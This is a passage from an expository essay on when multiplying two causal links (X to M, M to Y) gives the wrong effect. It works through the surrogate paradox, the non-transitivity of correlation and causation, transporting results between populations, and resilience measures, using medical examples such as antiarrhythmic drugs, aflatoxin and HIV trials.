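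A general rule explains the gap. Let *a* be the effect of X on one person's M, and *b* the effect of each unit of M on that person's Y. If Y responds to M in a straight line, X changes that person's Y by *a* × *b*. Now write *a* as its population mean plus that person's deviation from the mean, and do the same for *b*. Multiplying them gives four terms. Two of these contain a single deviation, and they average to zero because deviations from a mean always do. The other two remain:

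mean(*a* × *b*) = mean(*a*) × mean(*b*) + cov(*a*, *b*)

The last term, the *covariance*, is the average product of the two deviations. In the first half of the population, *a* is 1 above its mean and *b* is 2 below, and in the second half the signs are reversed. The covariance is therefore −2, and the average of *ab* is 1 × 1 − 2 = −1. In the previous section's example, where both links were stronger in older people, the covariance was +0.04, so the chained estimate was too low by 0.04.

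The product of the average links is correct if either effect is the same for everybody, or if the two effects vary independently. A covariance can't be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, so if both average links are positive and each effect's standard deviation is smaller than its mean, the chained estimate has the right sign, though perhaps the wrong size. In the example the standard deviations are 1 and 2, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

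Trials do not reveal these standard deviations. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. A randomised trial shows how M is distributed in each group, but not how the two distributions match up person by person. Results by subgroup help somewhat, because they reveal any covariance that comes from the characteristics that define the subgroups, such as age or sex.

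M does not have to harm anyone for the sign to be wrong. Chen and colleagues built an example around drugs for irregular heartbeats, a class that in real trials suppressed the irregular beats and increased deaths. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, reproduce its invented probabilities, which imply these effects:

| | Share of patients | Effect of drug on chance of normal rhythm | Effect of normal rhythm on chance of survival | Effect of drug on chance of survival |
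|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 70% | +0.97 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Smaller group | 30% | −0.19 | +0.98 | −0.19 |
| Average | | +0.62 | +0.30 | −0.05 |

A normal rhythm helps both groups. But the drug corrects the rhythm of people who would probably survive either way, and it disturbs the rhythm of some people who need a normal one to survive. Multiplying the average effects predicts that survival will rise by 19 percentage points, but it falls by 5.

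Imai (2022), in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, gives another example, in which both links average +0.2 but the average effect through M is −0.2. He compares a chain of two experiments with a single experiment that randomises X and measures both M and Y. The single experiment needs an untestable assumption to estimate the effect through M. The chain avoids that assumption but relies on other untestable ones.

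### When both experiments find nothing

The same mechanism can hide an effect completely. Karvanen and colleagues give an example using *exclusive or*, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A hidden variable U is 0 for half the population and 1 for the other half. M is the exclusive or of X and U, and Y is the exclusive or of M and U.

Let X be a drug, M a high level of a hormone, Y good health and U a gene variant. In people without the variant, the drug raises the hormone and the hormone makes them well. The variant reverses both effects, so in people who have it, the drug lowers the hormone and the hormone makes them ill.

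| | Hormone without drug | Hormone with drug | Health without drug | Health with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No variant | low | high | ill | well |
| Variant | high | low | ill | well |

In an experiment on the drug, half of the people who take it and half of those who don't have high hormone levels. In an experiment on the hormone, half of the people at each level are well. Karvanen and colleagues point out that the chain formula predicts a 50% chance of good health with or without the drug, although the drug makes everybody well. The average effect at each link is 0. But both effects are positive in one group and both are negative in the other, so their product is +1 in each group. The covariance between the two effects is therefore +1, which accounts for the drug's whole effect.

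Adding more people to either experiment would only give a more precise estimate of zero. Two null results therefore do not rule out an effect of X on Y, even when the whole effect goes through M. If researchers gave patients the drug and measured their health in the same trial, they would need only a handful of patients to detect the effect.

A hidden common cause is harmless in some other models. Suppose that

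M = 2X + U

Y = 0.5M − 2U

Here U strongly affects both M and Y. In one experiment, raising X by one unit raises M by 2, and in another, raising M by one unit raises Y by 0.5, so the chained estimate is 1. This is correct, because substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = X − 1.5U. U changes the levels of M and Y but not how strongly either responds, so *a* and *b* are the same for everyone and their covariance is zero.

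Survey data would still give a wrong answer in this model. Among people with the same X, those with one more unit of M also have one more unit of U, and their Y is 1.5 lower. An analyst who used that slope as the second link would predict that X lowers Y by 3.

Additive models like this are hard to defend when Y is binary. A patient with a 50% chance of recovery can gain 20 percentage points, but one with a 95% chance can gain at most 5. If whatever makes their baseline chances differ also affects how strongly M responds to X, the covariance is no longer zero.

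### Thresholds

So far, each person's Y has changed linearly with M. Suppose instead that Y improves by 10 units once M reaches 50 and does not otherwise depend on M. Everyone starts with M at 20. In one experiment, researchers raise M to 60 and report that Y improves by 0.25 units per unit of M (10 divided by 40). In another, X raises M from 20 to 30. Chaining the two results gives an estimated improvement of 2.5 units, but X has no effect on anyone's Y because nobody's M reaches 50.

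If people start at different levels of M, the chain's prediction can be too high or too low. An X that raises M by 10 helps only those who start between 40 and 50. If they are a tenth of the population, the average effect is 1, less than the chain predicts. If they are half, the average effect is 5, twice the prediction. The average change in M is 10 in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

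A threshold alone cannot reverse the sign, provided X never lowers M and higher M never makes Y worse, but the sign can reverse if Y first improves and then worsens as M rises. For example, if Y improves as M goes from 20 to 50 and worsens above that, an experiment in people with low M will give a positive second link, but an X that raises M in people who already have high M will harm them. A reader can avoid some of these errors by comparing the range of M in the two studies. The menu case would fail this comparison, because the sodium trials tested far larger cuts than the labels produced.

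### Different ways of changing M

Real experiments change M with a treatment, which may also affect Y directly, whereas the notation do(M) means setting M and nothing else. Suppose a treatment Z lowers M by 10 units and improves Y by 5, of which only 2 come through M. The study's estimate will be an improvement of 0.5 per unit of M, when the true figure is 0.2. If X lowers M by 10 units in some other way and has no direct effect on Y, the chained estimate of its effect will be 5, when the true effect is 2. A reader who checks only X for direct effects will miss the error, because it comes from Z's direct effect.

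For example, many countries approve drugs because they lower blood pressure, on the understanding that this prevents heart attacks and strokes. Yin and colleagues cite a case-control study by Psaty and colleagues in which one class of these drugs, calcium channel blockers, was associated with more heart attacks among patients with high blood pressure. An association from such a study does not establish harm, but it gave researchers reason to doubt that lowering blood pressure has the same benefit whichever drug is used.

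Psychological mediators are even harder to set. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, discuss an experiment by Brader and colleagues in which Americans read a news story about immigration. Versions of the story differed in tone and in whether they pictured a Latino man or a white man. Readers of the negative story with the Latino picture were the most anxious and the most opposed to immigration. To measure separately how anxiety affects views on immigration, the second link, researchers would have to make people anxious some other way, perhaps with a frightening film. But anxiety about a film may not affect those views as anxiety about immigrants does, and the film might also change them other than through anxiety.

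Imai and colleagues require that the manipulation of M affect Y only through M. They note that this is hardest when changing M takes a strong intervention, and that participants may have to be unaware of what the experimenters are doing. They propose randomly encouraging people towards some value of M instead of imposing it. Encouragement is less likely to have side effects, but it is informative only about the people whose M responds to it.

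Measuring X, M and Y in one trial doesn't settle how X works either. Imai and colleagues studied the case where X is randomised and M and Y each take two values. Without further assumptions, the possible range for the average effect through M always includes zero, so the trial can't show whether that effect is positive or negative. But it does show the total effect of X on Y, which is what a chained estimate is meant to provide.

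### When the links are only correlations

Many papers report correlations and make no claim about effects. A correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. If *r*(X,M) and *r*(M,Y) come from the same population, they limit *r*(X,Y) to the range

*r*(X,M) × *r*(M,Y) ± √[(1 − *r*(X,M)²) × (1 − *r*(M,Y)²)]

If two of the correlations among three variables are both 0.5, the third can be anything from −0.5 to 1 (0.25 ± 0.75), as a reader commented under Giles's *Correlation isn't necessarily transitive* (2015).

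*When is correlation transitive* derives the limits from geometry. It represents each variable as an arrow, and the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°. If X is 60° from M and M is 60° from Y, then X and Y can be anywhere from 0° to 120° apart, so their correlation can be anywhere from 1 to −0.5. R-bloggers' *Non transitivity of correlation for random vectors in dimension 3* derives the same limits algebraically from the fact that the determinant of a correlation matrix cannot be negative.

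Suppose an exam has a mathematics paper and a language paper with equally spread marks, and candidates who do well on one tend to do badly on the other, with a correlation of −0.5. The total mark then has a correlation of 0.5 with each paper. Someone who knew only those two figures might conclude that candidates who are good at mathematics tend to be good at languages, but the correlation between the papers is the lowest that those figures allow.

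The limits guarantee a positive *r*(X,Y) only if the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1, as when both correlations exceed 0.71. Even then, they guarantee only a positive correlation, not a positive effect. Yin and colleagues note that X can raise M and lower Y even when M and Y are perfectly correlated. Suppose treatment raises M by 3, and Y equals M in untreated people and M − 5 in treated people. The correlation between M and Y is 1 within each group, but treatment lowers Y by 2.

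### Is causation transitive?

Another reader of Giles's post remarked that causality, by contrast, is transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Philosophers have disputed this for decades, mainly with examples about single events, though many people find it obvious.

*Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) discusses Hitchcock's best-known example, in which a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, dodges and survives. The boulder caused him to dodge, and dodging caused him to survive. Yet it seems absurd to say that the boulder caused him to survive.

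In Hall's example, Billy has a disease that is unpleasant but not fatal. One dose of a medicine cures it, and a second dose would kill him. The doctor on Monday gives him a dose, so the doctor on Tuesday does not. Monday's dose caused the Tuesday doctor to withhold a second one, and withholding it kept Billy alive. But Monday's dose did not save his life, because without it he would have been ill and alive. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, uses this case to show that causation is not transitive under the definition he and Pearl developed in *Causes and Explanations*.

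Lewis, by contrast, built transitivity into his account of causation and accepted the odd results, so for him the boulder is one of the causes of the hiker's survival. Hall proposed that people have two concepts of causation. *Production*, in which one event brings about another through a connected process, is transitive. *Dependence*, in which the second event would not have happened without the first, is not. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* recommends replacing questions about causes with questions about functions. Survival is a function of the boulder and the dodge, and the dodge is itself a function of the boulder. Substituting the second function into the first shows that the hiker survives with or without the boulder, so the boulder makes no difference to survival.

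For a chained estimate, only dependence matters, since P(Y | do(X)) describes how Y would differ if X did. Lewis did not claim that dependence is transitive, which is why he defined causation by chains of dependence. Someone can agree with him about the boulder and still have no reason to trust the product of two links. The boulder has a direct effect on survival that cancels its effect through dodging. Monday's dose is similar because it makes a dose on Tuesday dangerous.

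Eells and Sober (1983), in *Probabilistic Causality and the Question of Transitivity*, looked for conditions under which causes that only raise probabilities form reliable chains. On the view they examined, a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every background context, meaning every combination of the other relevant factors. Roughly, they showed that if X causes M and M causes Y in this sense, and X makes no further difference to Y once M and the context are fixed, then X causes Y. Within each context, the effect of X on Y is the product of the effects of the two links, which is positive because both are positive.

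The hiker example violates the last condition, because the boulder still affects the outcome once the dodge is fixed. The example of the population in two halves violates the first, because X raises M in only one half. If a link is reversed in even one small group, the guarantee no longer holds, though the average effect may not change sign.

### Criteria that exclude the paradox

VanderWeele's criterion for surrogates has a similar logic but allows direct effects that are never harmful. As Ma and colleagues state it, X cannot lower Y on average if two conditions hold among people who share the same hidden causes of M and Y. The average of Y must never fall when X or M rises, and raising X must never reduce the chance that M exceeds any given level. Unlike multiplying the links, this criterion works even with thresholds, but it gives only the direction of the effect.

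Nobody has observed the hidden causes, so nobody can check the groups they define. MacCormick and colleagues accept that researchers must use judgement to answer VanderWeele's three questions, based on what is known about the biology. If the answer to each is "probably not", a researcher can have more confidence in the surrogate. A "yes" does not prove the surrogate invalid, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

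Other criteria avoid hidden variables. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions from work by Parast and colleagues:

1. Within each treatment group, people with higher M tend to have higher Y.
2. Treatment shifts the whole distribution of M upwards, or at least never downwards.
3. At any given level of M, treated people do at least as well as untreated people.

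If the untreated group had the treated group's distribution of M but kept its own relationship between M and Y, Y would not get worse, by the first two conditions. If that relationship were then replaced with the treated group's, Y would again not get worse, by the third condition. These two changes turn the untreated group into the treated group, so Y is no worse in the treated group. The proof holds even if M does not affect Y.

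But checking the third condition requires measurements of Y in treated people, which is direct evidence. The criterion is therefore useful when an earlier trial measured everything and a later one will measure only M. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) makes this point and proposes ways to measure how much the later study could differ from the earlier one before the paradox appeared. If nobody has changed X and measured Y, the third condition is another assumption.

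Yin and colleagues ask what the available data can establish without such an assumption. They take X, M and Y to have two values each, with 1 the better value of M and Y, and assume that M carries the whole effect. Three things are known: how M and Y occur together in untreated people, how often treated people have M = 1, and the average effect of M on Y, written γ. With two values each, there are only 16 types of person, defined by how M responds to X and how Y responds to M. Yin and colleagues search all the mixtures of these types that fit the data for the highest and lowest possible effects of X. The paradox is impossible if γ exceeds the smaller of these two numbers:

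2 × P(M = 1, Y = 1 | X = 0) + P(M = 0, Y = 0 | X = 0)

P(M = 0 | X = 1) + P(M = 1, Y = 1 | X = 0)

If γ is at or below this threshold, some population with the paradox fits the data equally well, so no analysis of those data can rule out the paradox. Knowing only that γ is positive is never enough to rule it out.

Yin and colleagues demonstrate this with two invented populations, each made up of two equal groups. (One probability in the first population appears in the paper as 0.40, but it has to be 0.04 to give the reported results.)

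| | Effect of X on M | Effect of M on Y | Effect of X on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population, group 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.04 |
| First population, group 2 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.24 |
| First population, average | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.14 |
| Second population, group 1 | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.12 |
| Second population, group 2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| Second population, average | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.10 |

Both populations would produce the same data, including the same average links, so the chained estimate for both is +0.02. This estimate is too low for the first population and has the wrong sign for the second.

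The threshold is very hard to meet in practice. Yin and colleagues applied it to intensive blood-pressure treatment in people with type 2 diabetes, with M as freedom from high blood pressure after a year and Y as ten-year survival. They assumed from published figures that normal blood pressure raises the chance of survival by 0.0135, but the increase would have to exceed 0.688 to exclude the paradox. With the available data, the treatment could change the chance of survival by anything from −0.331 to +0.165. Allowing for a direct effect widens the range to between −0.835 and +0.165 and raises the threshold to 0.927. The threshold includes the share of untreated people who already have both a good M and a good Y, so the effect of M on Y will be too small to meet it whenever most people avoid the bad outcome anyway.

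This does not make the paradox likely for blood pressure. The lowest figure requires a population in which normal pressure kills a great many people and the treatment happens to reach them. A physician may have good biological reasons to dismiss that possibility, but the two links alone do not rule it out. Yin and colleagues recommend that trials of such drugs also record long-term deaths.

Ma and colleagues offer a more modest guarantee that limits how many people X can harm. If M has two values and carries the whole effect, the share of people harmed cannot exceed the share in whom X worsens M plus the share in whom M worsens Y. With three values of M, this limit can fail. Suppose a tenth of people do badly only at the middle level, and another tenth do well only at the middle level. Raising M from one level to another across the whole population harms at most a tenth of people. But if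 X moves the first group from low to middle and the second from middle to high, it harms a fifth.

Liu and colleagues treat the relationship between a person's treated and untreated outcomes as unknown, within limits that the analyst sets. They then look for the rescaled version of M that best predicts individual effects on Y in the worst case within those limits. When the data are compatible with M and Y moving in opposite directions, the rescaled surrogate shrinks towards zero, so it predicts little or no effect instead of risking the wrong sign. The method requires a randomised trial that measured M and Y in the same people. In simulations, guarding against the worst case made predictions less accurate when the surrogate was a good one.

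## When the links come from different populations

The failures in the previous section can all happen within one population. Published estimates of the two links usually come from different populations, and a chained estimate can then be wrong even if both studies are sound and nothing confounds M and Y.

Suppose a trial finds that each unit of M raises Y by 4 in old people and by 1 in young people. Four fifths of the participants are old, so the trial reports an average of 3.4 for the second link. A researcher wants to know the effect of X on Y in a town where only a fifth of the people are old. A study there finds that X raises M by 0.5 in the old and by 2 in the young, which averages 1.7. X affects Y only through M, and both links vary only with age.

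| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the published averages | 1.7 × 3.4 | 5.78 |
| Reweight the second link to the town's ages, then multiply | 1.7 × 1.6 | 2.72 |
| Multiply within each age group, then average | 0.2 × (0.5 × 4) + 0.8 × (2 × 1) | 2.0 |

The last answer is correct. Reweighting corrects for the trial having too many old people, but it does not remove the covariance described in the previous section. Here the covariance is −0.72, because X changes M most in young people, in whom M affects the outcome least.

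The trial's average alone would not have been enough to find the right answer. The average would also have been 3.4 if M had raised Y by 3.4 at every age, and then 5.78 would have been correct.

The correct estimate is also less certain than the trial's size suggests. It equals 0.1 times the second link in the old plus 1.6 times the second link in the young, so it depends sixteen times as heavily on the young, who were only a fifth of the participants.

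### Marking where two populations differ

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a method for deciding when an effect can be transported. They build a *selection diagram* by starting from a causal diagram that both populations share and adding square nodes labelled S. An arrow runs from an S node to every variable that may arise differently in the two populations. Missing arrows again represent assumptions, so leaving out an S arrow into Y means assuming that Y responds to its causes in the same way in both populations. If every variable has an S arrow, the populations share nothing that would justify using one to learn about the other.

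In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want the effect in New York, where people are older. The only S arrow points to age. The effect at each age *z* is then the same in both cities, and only the mix of ages needs correcting:

P*(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | do(X), z) × P*(z)

The asterisk marks New York. Its age distribution comes from a survey, and everything else comes from the trial.

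Demographers have used reweighting for a century, as Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge. The statistician Andrew Gelman's review of Pearl's popular book, *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), rejects the book's suggestion that such problems had looked hopeless before. Statisticians already had regression models with interactions, and poststratification, which is reweighting by subgroup. The diagrams add a way to work out whether reweighting by a particular variable is correct.

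Reweighting a trial's results to match another population is sometimes a mistake. Suppose a trial in Los Angeles recorded language skill instead of age. Skill affects neither the treatment nor the outcome, but it varies with age, and age changes how people respond. New Yorkers have different skills from Angelenos. If this is because they learn the language younger, and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the average effect in Los Angeles also applies in New York, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles average may be wrong for New York. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so a researcher also has to know why the populations differ.

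An S arrow into X is harmless, because random assignment removes any difference in who seeks treatment, but an arrow into Y is much more serious. If New Yorkers may respond differently for reasons that nobody recorded, researchers can't determine their response from the trial and must estimate the effect from New York's own data. A hidden common cause of X and Y can make that impossible.

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) turns these rules into a procedure that returns a formula whenever one exists. *Causal Transportability of Experiments on Controllable Subsets of Variables* (Lee and Honavar, 2013) does the same when experimenters in the first population could set only some of the variables, such as M but not X.

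### The transport formula for a chain

Suppose that one population supplies the first link, another supplies the second, and the researcher wants the effect in a third. If M carries the whole effect and no hidden cause affects both M and Y, then

P*(Y | do(X)) = Σₘ P₁(m | do(X)) × P₂(Y | do(m))

P₁ is the population that supplied the first link, and P₂ is the one that supplied the second. Each study has to match the target population only in its own link. Tikka and Karvanen derive a formula of this kind for two source populations that both differ from the target. M arises differently in P₂, but this does not matter because the experimenters set M. Nor does it matter that Y arises differently in P₁, since the formula does not use data on Y from P₁.

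If the links vary with a recorded characteristic *w*, such as age, the earlier formula for such cases, now labelled by population, is

P*(Y | do(X)) = Σ P*(w) × P₁(m | do(X), w) × P₂(Y | do(m), w), summing over m and w

The three factors can come from a census, a trial of X and a trial of M. This calculation gave 2.0 for the town. It requires that, among people with the same *w*, each link be the same in its trial as in the target population.

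These formulas allow any variable to modify any effect. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that stronger assumptions make more effects transportable. For instance, if each unit of M adds the same amount to everyone's Y, the published average effect applies in any population, and separate estimates by age group are unnecessary.

*Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes a case, taken from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in which only the first link changed. In Tamil Nadu, a programme that included extra food for young children and advice for their mothers cut severe malnutrition by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little or no effect. The children's biology was unlikely to differ much, so the effect of food eaten on nutrition was probably similar in both places.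 But families in Bangladesh often gave the food to other members or used it to replace the child's usual meals. Men did the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law, not the mother, made the decisions about food. In a selection diagram, an S arrow would point to M, the food that children ate. Planners in Bangladesh could have reused the evidence on how food affects nutrition, but they needed to measure again how the programme affected what children ate.

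Populations also change over time. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial that measured a drug (X), cholesterol (M) and heart disease (Y), and found cholesterol to be a good surrogate. Manufacturers then start selling other substances that lower cholesterol, so the drug's users no longer have the cholesterol levels seen in the trial. The updated effect is

P*(Y | do(X)) = Σₘ P(Y | do(X), m) × P*(m | x)

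The derivation takes three steps:

1. Split the new population by cholesterol level, which gives P*(Y | do(X), m) × P*(m | do(X)) for each level.
2. Replace P*(m | do(X)) with P*(m | x) from a new survey, because nothing confounds the drug and cholesterol.
3. Replace P*(Y | do(X), m) with the figure from the old trial, because only cholesterol has changed.

For example, suppose that in the trial, 10% of treated people with low cholesterol and 30% of those with high cholesterol developed heart disease. If half of the treated people in the trial had low cholesterol, their overall rate was 20%. If 80% of treated people have low cholesterol today, the rate is now 14%. The formula allows for a direct effect of the drug because the old trial measured heart disease at each combination of drug and cholesterol, whereas a pure chain has no such trial. If people who take the drug differ from others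 in ways that affect cholesterol, the survey in step 2 will give misleading results, but a new randomised trial that measures only cholesterol can replace it.

### Mismatches in measurement, range and duration

Chaining two studies of the same people can still give a wrong estimate if the studies measured M differently, as the salt survey and the sodium trials did. Suppose a questionnaire records only half of any real change in M, so that when X raises M by 4 units, it records 2. If the second link comes from a trial that used an accurate laboratory test, the chained estimate will be half the true effect. If both studies had used the questionnaire, the errors would have cancelled, because the second would have found twice as large an effect per recorded unit. Using the same biased measure in both studies can therefore distort the estimate less than using an accurate measure in one of them.

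Standardised results hide a similar problem. Suppose X raises a test score by 5 points in a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 5, so the paper reports an effect of 1 standard deviation. A second study, in a group with a standard deviation of 10, finds that raising the score by 1 standard deviation raises Y by 6. Multiplying the two effects gives 6, but 5 points are only half a standard deviation in the second group, so the answer should be 3.

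A different range of M can reverse the sign of the treatment's effect on Y. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) reports a simulation in which M averaged 3 in untreated people and 4 in treated people in the earlier studies, but 4.75 and 5.25 in a new study. Treatment still raised M in the new study, but the probability that it lowered Y was 0.59.

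For example, suppose Y equals 2M in untreated people and M + 3.5 in treated people. At the earlier averages of M, Y is 6 without treatment and 7.5 with it, a gain of 1.5. At the new averages, Y is 9.5 without treatment and 8.75 with it, a loss of 0.75. The equations are the same in both cases, but the treatment weakens the effect of M on Y, which reduces Y more when M is high.

Differences in trial length can make a chained estimate too low or too high. The longer sodium trials gave a steeper rate, so a second link estimated from short trials may be too small. The estimate can be too high if the effect on the mediator, M, fades. Suppose a 12-week trial finds that an exercise app lowers M by 10 units, and a five-year trial finds that keeping M 10 units lower prevents 5 heart attacks per 100 people. The app prevents that many only if people's M stays 10 units lower for five years. If they stop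 exercising after six months, the product of the two links could be several times too high.

Laboratory results may also fail to hold in the body. Laboratory studies found that the herbal remedy St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that help break down about half of known drugs, including many steroids. Someone who chained these findings together would predict that the herb lowers steroid levels. But Howick and colleagues report a clinical study suggesting that it did not lower androgenic steroid levels, presumably because the body somehow compensated.

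### The extrapolator's circle

All these corrections require knowledge of the target population. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the *extrapolator's circle*. To justify applying a result from mice to humans, a researcher must show that the relevant mechanism is similar in humans. But someone who knew the human mechanism that well would already know the effect in humans and wouldn't need the mouse study.

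Transport formulas reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the cholesterol example, researchers need only survey cholesterol in the new population, which is much less work than a heart disease trial. But they also assume that no S arrow points to Y, which is a claim about how the new population would respond. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that drawing a selection diagram takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary one.

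In Steel's reply, *comparative process tracing*, researchers first work out the mechanism step by step in the animal, then compare animal and human only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. They can often skip the early stages, because an early difference matters only if it produces a difference later. If every route to the outcome passes through one late stage, a bottleneck, comparing that stage may be enough. *Models and mechanisms*, which also proposes the method, sets two tests for any account of extrapolation from animals. The account must work even when the animal and the human differ in relevant ways, and it must let researchers judge the animal's suitability from limited information about humans.

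Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes cancer far more readily in rats than in mice. Researchers asked which animal was the better guide to humans:

1. In all three species, the body first converts aflatoxin into the same harmful product. Mice do this even faster than rats.
2. Mice then neutralise the product very effectively. Rats and humans do not.
3. In rats, the product binds to DNA in liver cells, and those cells develop a characteristic mutation. Researchers found the same mutation in human cells in the laboratory.

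Steel concludes that the rat is the better model.

Howick and colleagues raise four objections. Knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete, so researchers may identify the wrong bottleneck or miss a route that bypasses it. Most of that knowledge comes from tightly controlled laboratory work, which can itself be hard to extrapolate from, as with St John's wort. Mechanisms can also behave paradoxically. For example, drugs for epilepsy sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes worsen depression. Finally, they argue that Steel does not escape the circle. Researchers had to study humans to establish that the first two stages were similar, which Howick and colleagues think made the rat studies redundant.

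The last objection seems too strong. Howick and colleagues themselves point out that the evidence on the second stage came from human blood samples and did not include clinical outcomes. It could show that humans fail to neutralise the poison, but not that they get cancer as a result. Human samples therefore gave evidence about the first link, from aflatoxin to its harmful product, and rats gave evidence about the second, from that product to tumours. The other objections remain. For example, human livers might repair the damaged DNA better than rat livers do, and comparing the earlier stages would not reveal this.

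Philosophers disagree about how much mechanisms matter for extrapolation. Williamson (2019) argues that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, and that this requirement accounts for extrapolation better than standard evidence-based medicine does. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, deny that extrapolation requires evidence of mechanisms.

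Howick and colleagues accept that knowing the mechanism sometimes helps, particularly as a warning. The anti-inflammatory drug benoxaprofen did well in trials of people aged 18 to 65 but killed a significant number of elderly patients once doctors began prescribing it routinely. Doctors could have foreseen the danger, because the liver breaks down the drug and frail old people have weaker livers. Mechanisms also matter for aspirin, which helps people whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one. A brain scan shows which kind of stroke a patient has had, and therefore which trial results apply.

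A known mechanism is a less reliable guide to fixing a failed programme, because the fix may set off a new mechanism. Howick and colleagues imagine consultants who correctly identify why the food in Bangladesh did not reach mothers and arrange to deliver it to them directly. Husbands and mothers-in-law might resent this and become abusive.

### How far the second link can shift

Instead of assuming that the second link is the same in both populations, a researcher can ask how different it would have to be to reverse the predicted sign. Hsiao, Tian and Parast do this in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*. They consider an earlier trial, Study A, that measured M and Y in treated and untreated people, and a new trial, Study B, that measured only M. Their algorithm works as follows:

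1. Use Study A to draw two curves that show the average Y at each level of M, one for treated and one for untreated people.
2. Generate a random pair of alternative curves that stray from the originals by a controlled amount.
3. Read off a predicted Y for each person in Study B from their M and the alternative curve for their group.
4. Subtract the untreated average from the treated average to get a predicted effect on Y.
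5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 500.

The *resilience probability* is the share of predicted effects below zero. Despite the name, a high value means a high risk that the treatment is harmful, though one sentence in the paper's discussion reverses this. The *resilience bound* is a low percentile of the predicted effects, such as the 10th, so a positive bound is reassuring. The *resilience set* contains every setting of the random curves that keeps the bound at or above zero.

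The researchers tried the method on two HIV trials that each compared three drugs with two. The mediator M was the change over 24 weeks in the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and the outcome Y was the change in the amount of virus. Study A had 830 patients and Study B had 352. The resilience probability was 0.014, with a standard error of about the same size. The bound was 0.41, so about 90% of the predicted effects were more favourable than 0.41. The paper therefore suggests that the risk of a reversed sign may be low. Nobody can check this against the actual effect on Y in Study B, because its data don't include virus measurements.

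The result also depends on how far the analyst allows the curves to deviate, and one earlier trial provides little basis for deciding this. With the type of random curve used here, the predicted effects follow a normal distribution whose width is proportional to the typical size of the deviations. The published figures imply that doubling that size would raise the probability of harm from about 1% to roughly 14% and make the bound negative. The resilience set is therefore more informative than any single probability, because it shows under which deviations the conclusion still holds.

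With many earlier trials, researchers can estimate how much effects vary between trials instead of choosing a value. Elliott and colleagues treat each trial's effects on M and Y as a pair drawn from a two-dimensional bell curve, then calculate the probability that a new trial will find a benefit for M and a harm for Y. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) explains that a strong correlation between the two effects does not rule out this result. Some trials will still find harm to Y if the treatment's effect on Y is usually small. When both effects are usually large, such a reversal is unlikely even if the correlation is weak. The paper also extends the method to calculate the risk separately for patients with different characteristics, since a new trial with a different mix of patients may face a higher risk than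 the earlier ones.

Hsiao and Parast combine the two approaches. They fit flexible curves to all the earlier studies and use the differences between those studies to estimate how much a new study might differ. In simulations with ten earlier studies, the method usually came close to the true probability, but the estimates depended on the shape of the curves. In one case where the true probability of harm was 0.08, the average estimate was 0.08 with flexible curves and 0.84 with straight lines.

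Hsiao and Parast also applied their method to a schizophrenia trial, treating the patients of each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate study. M was the change on an 18-item symptom scale, and Y was the change on a fuller 30-item scale. They held back two psychiatrists and predicted their results from the other 26. For the psychiatrist whose patients showed benefit on M but harm on Y, the estimated probability of harm was 0.15. For the one whose patients benefited on both scales, it was 0.02. Hsiao and Parast say this shows that the method can distinguish the two situations. But the standard errors were 0.35 and 0.31, far larger than the difference between the estimates, so the result is only weak evidence for their claim.

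Each of these methods needs at least one earlier study that measured Y in both treated and untreated people, which a pure chain lacks. A researcher who has only the two links can do a rougher version by hand. In the town at the start of this section, the estimate reaches zero if the second link in the young falls from 1 to −0.25. If only the second link in the old changes, it has to fall from 4 to −16 to have the same effect. The researcher should therefore look for any sign that M harms the town's young people, even slightly, and can worry much less about the old.

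## What randomised trials found when they tested the chain

Researchers have later tested some chained estimates by measuring the effect directly. Most of these cases come from medicine, where a drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint is often known years before its effect on deaths. The best-known cases are dramatic, so they show how a chained estimate can succeed or fail but not how often each happens. Estimating those frequencies requires records of whole classes of drugs and endpoints.

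### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. People with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress the beats, so in the 1980s many doctors inferred that the drugs would save lives. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) reports that hundreds of thousands of patients a year took drugs of this class for a purpose regulators had not approved.

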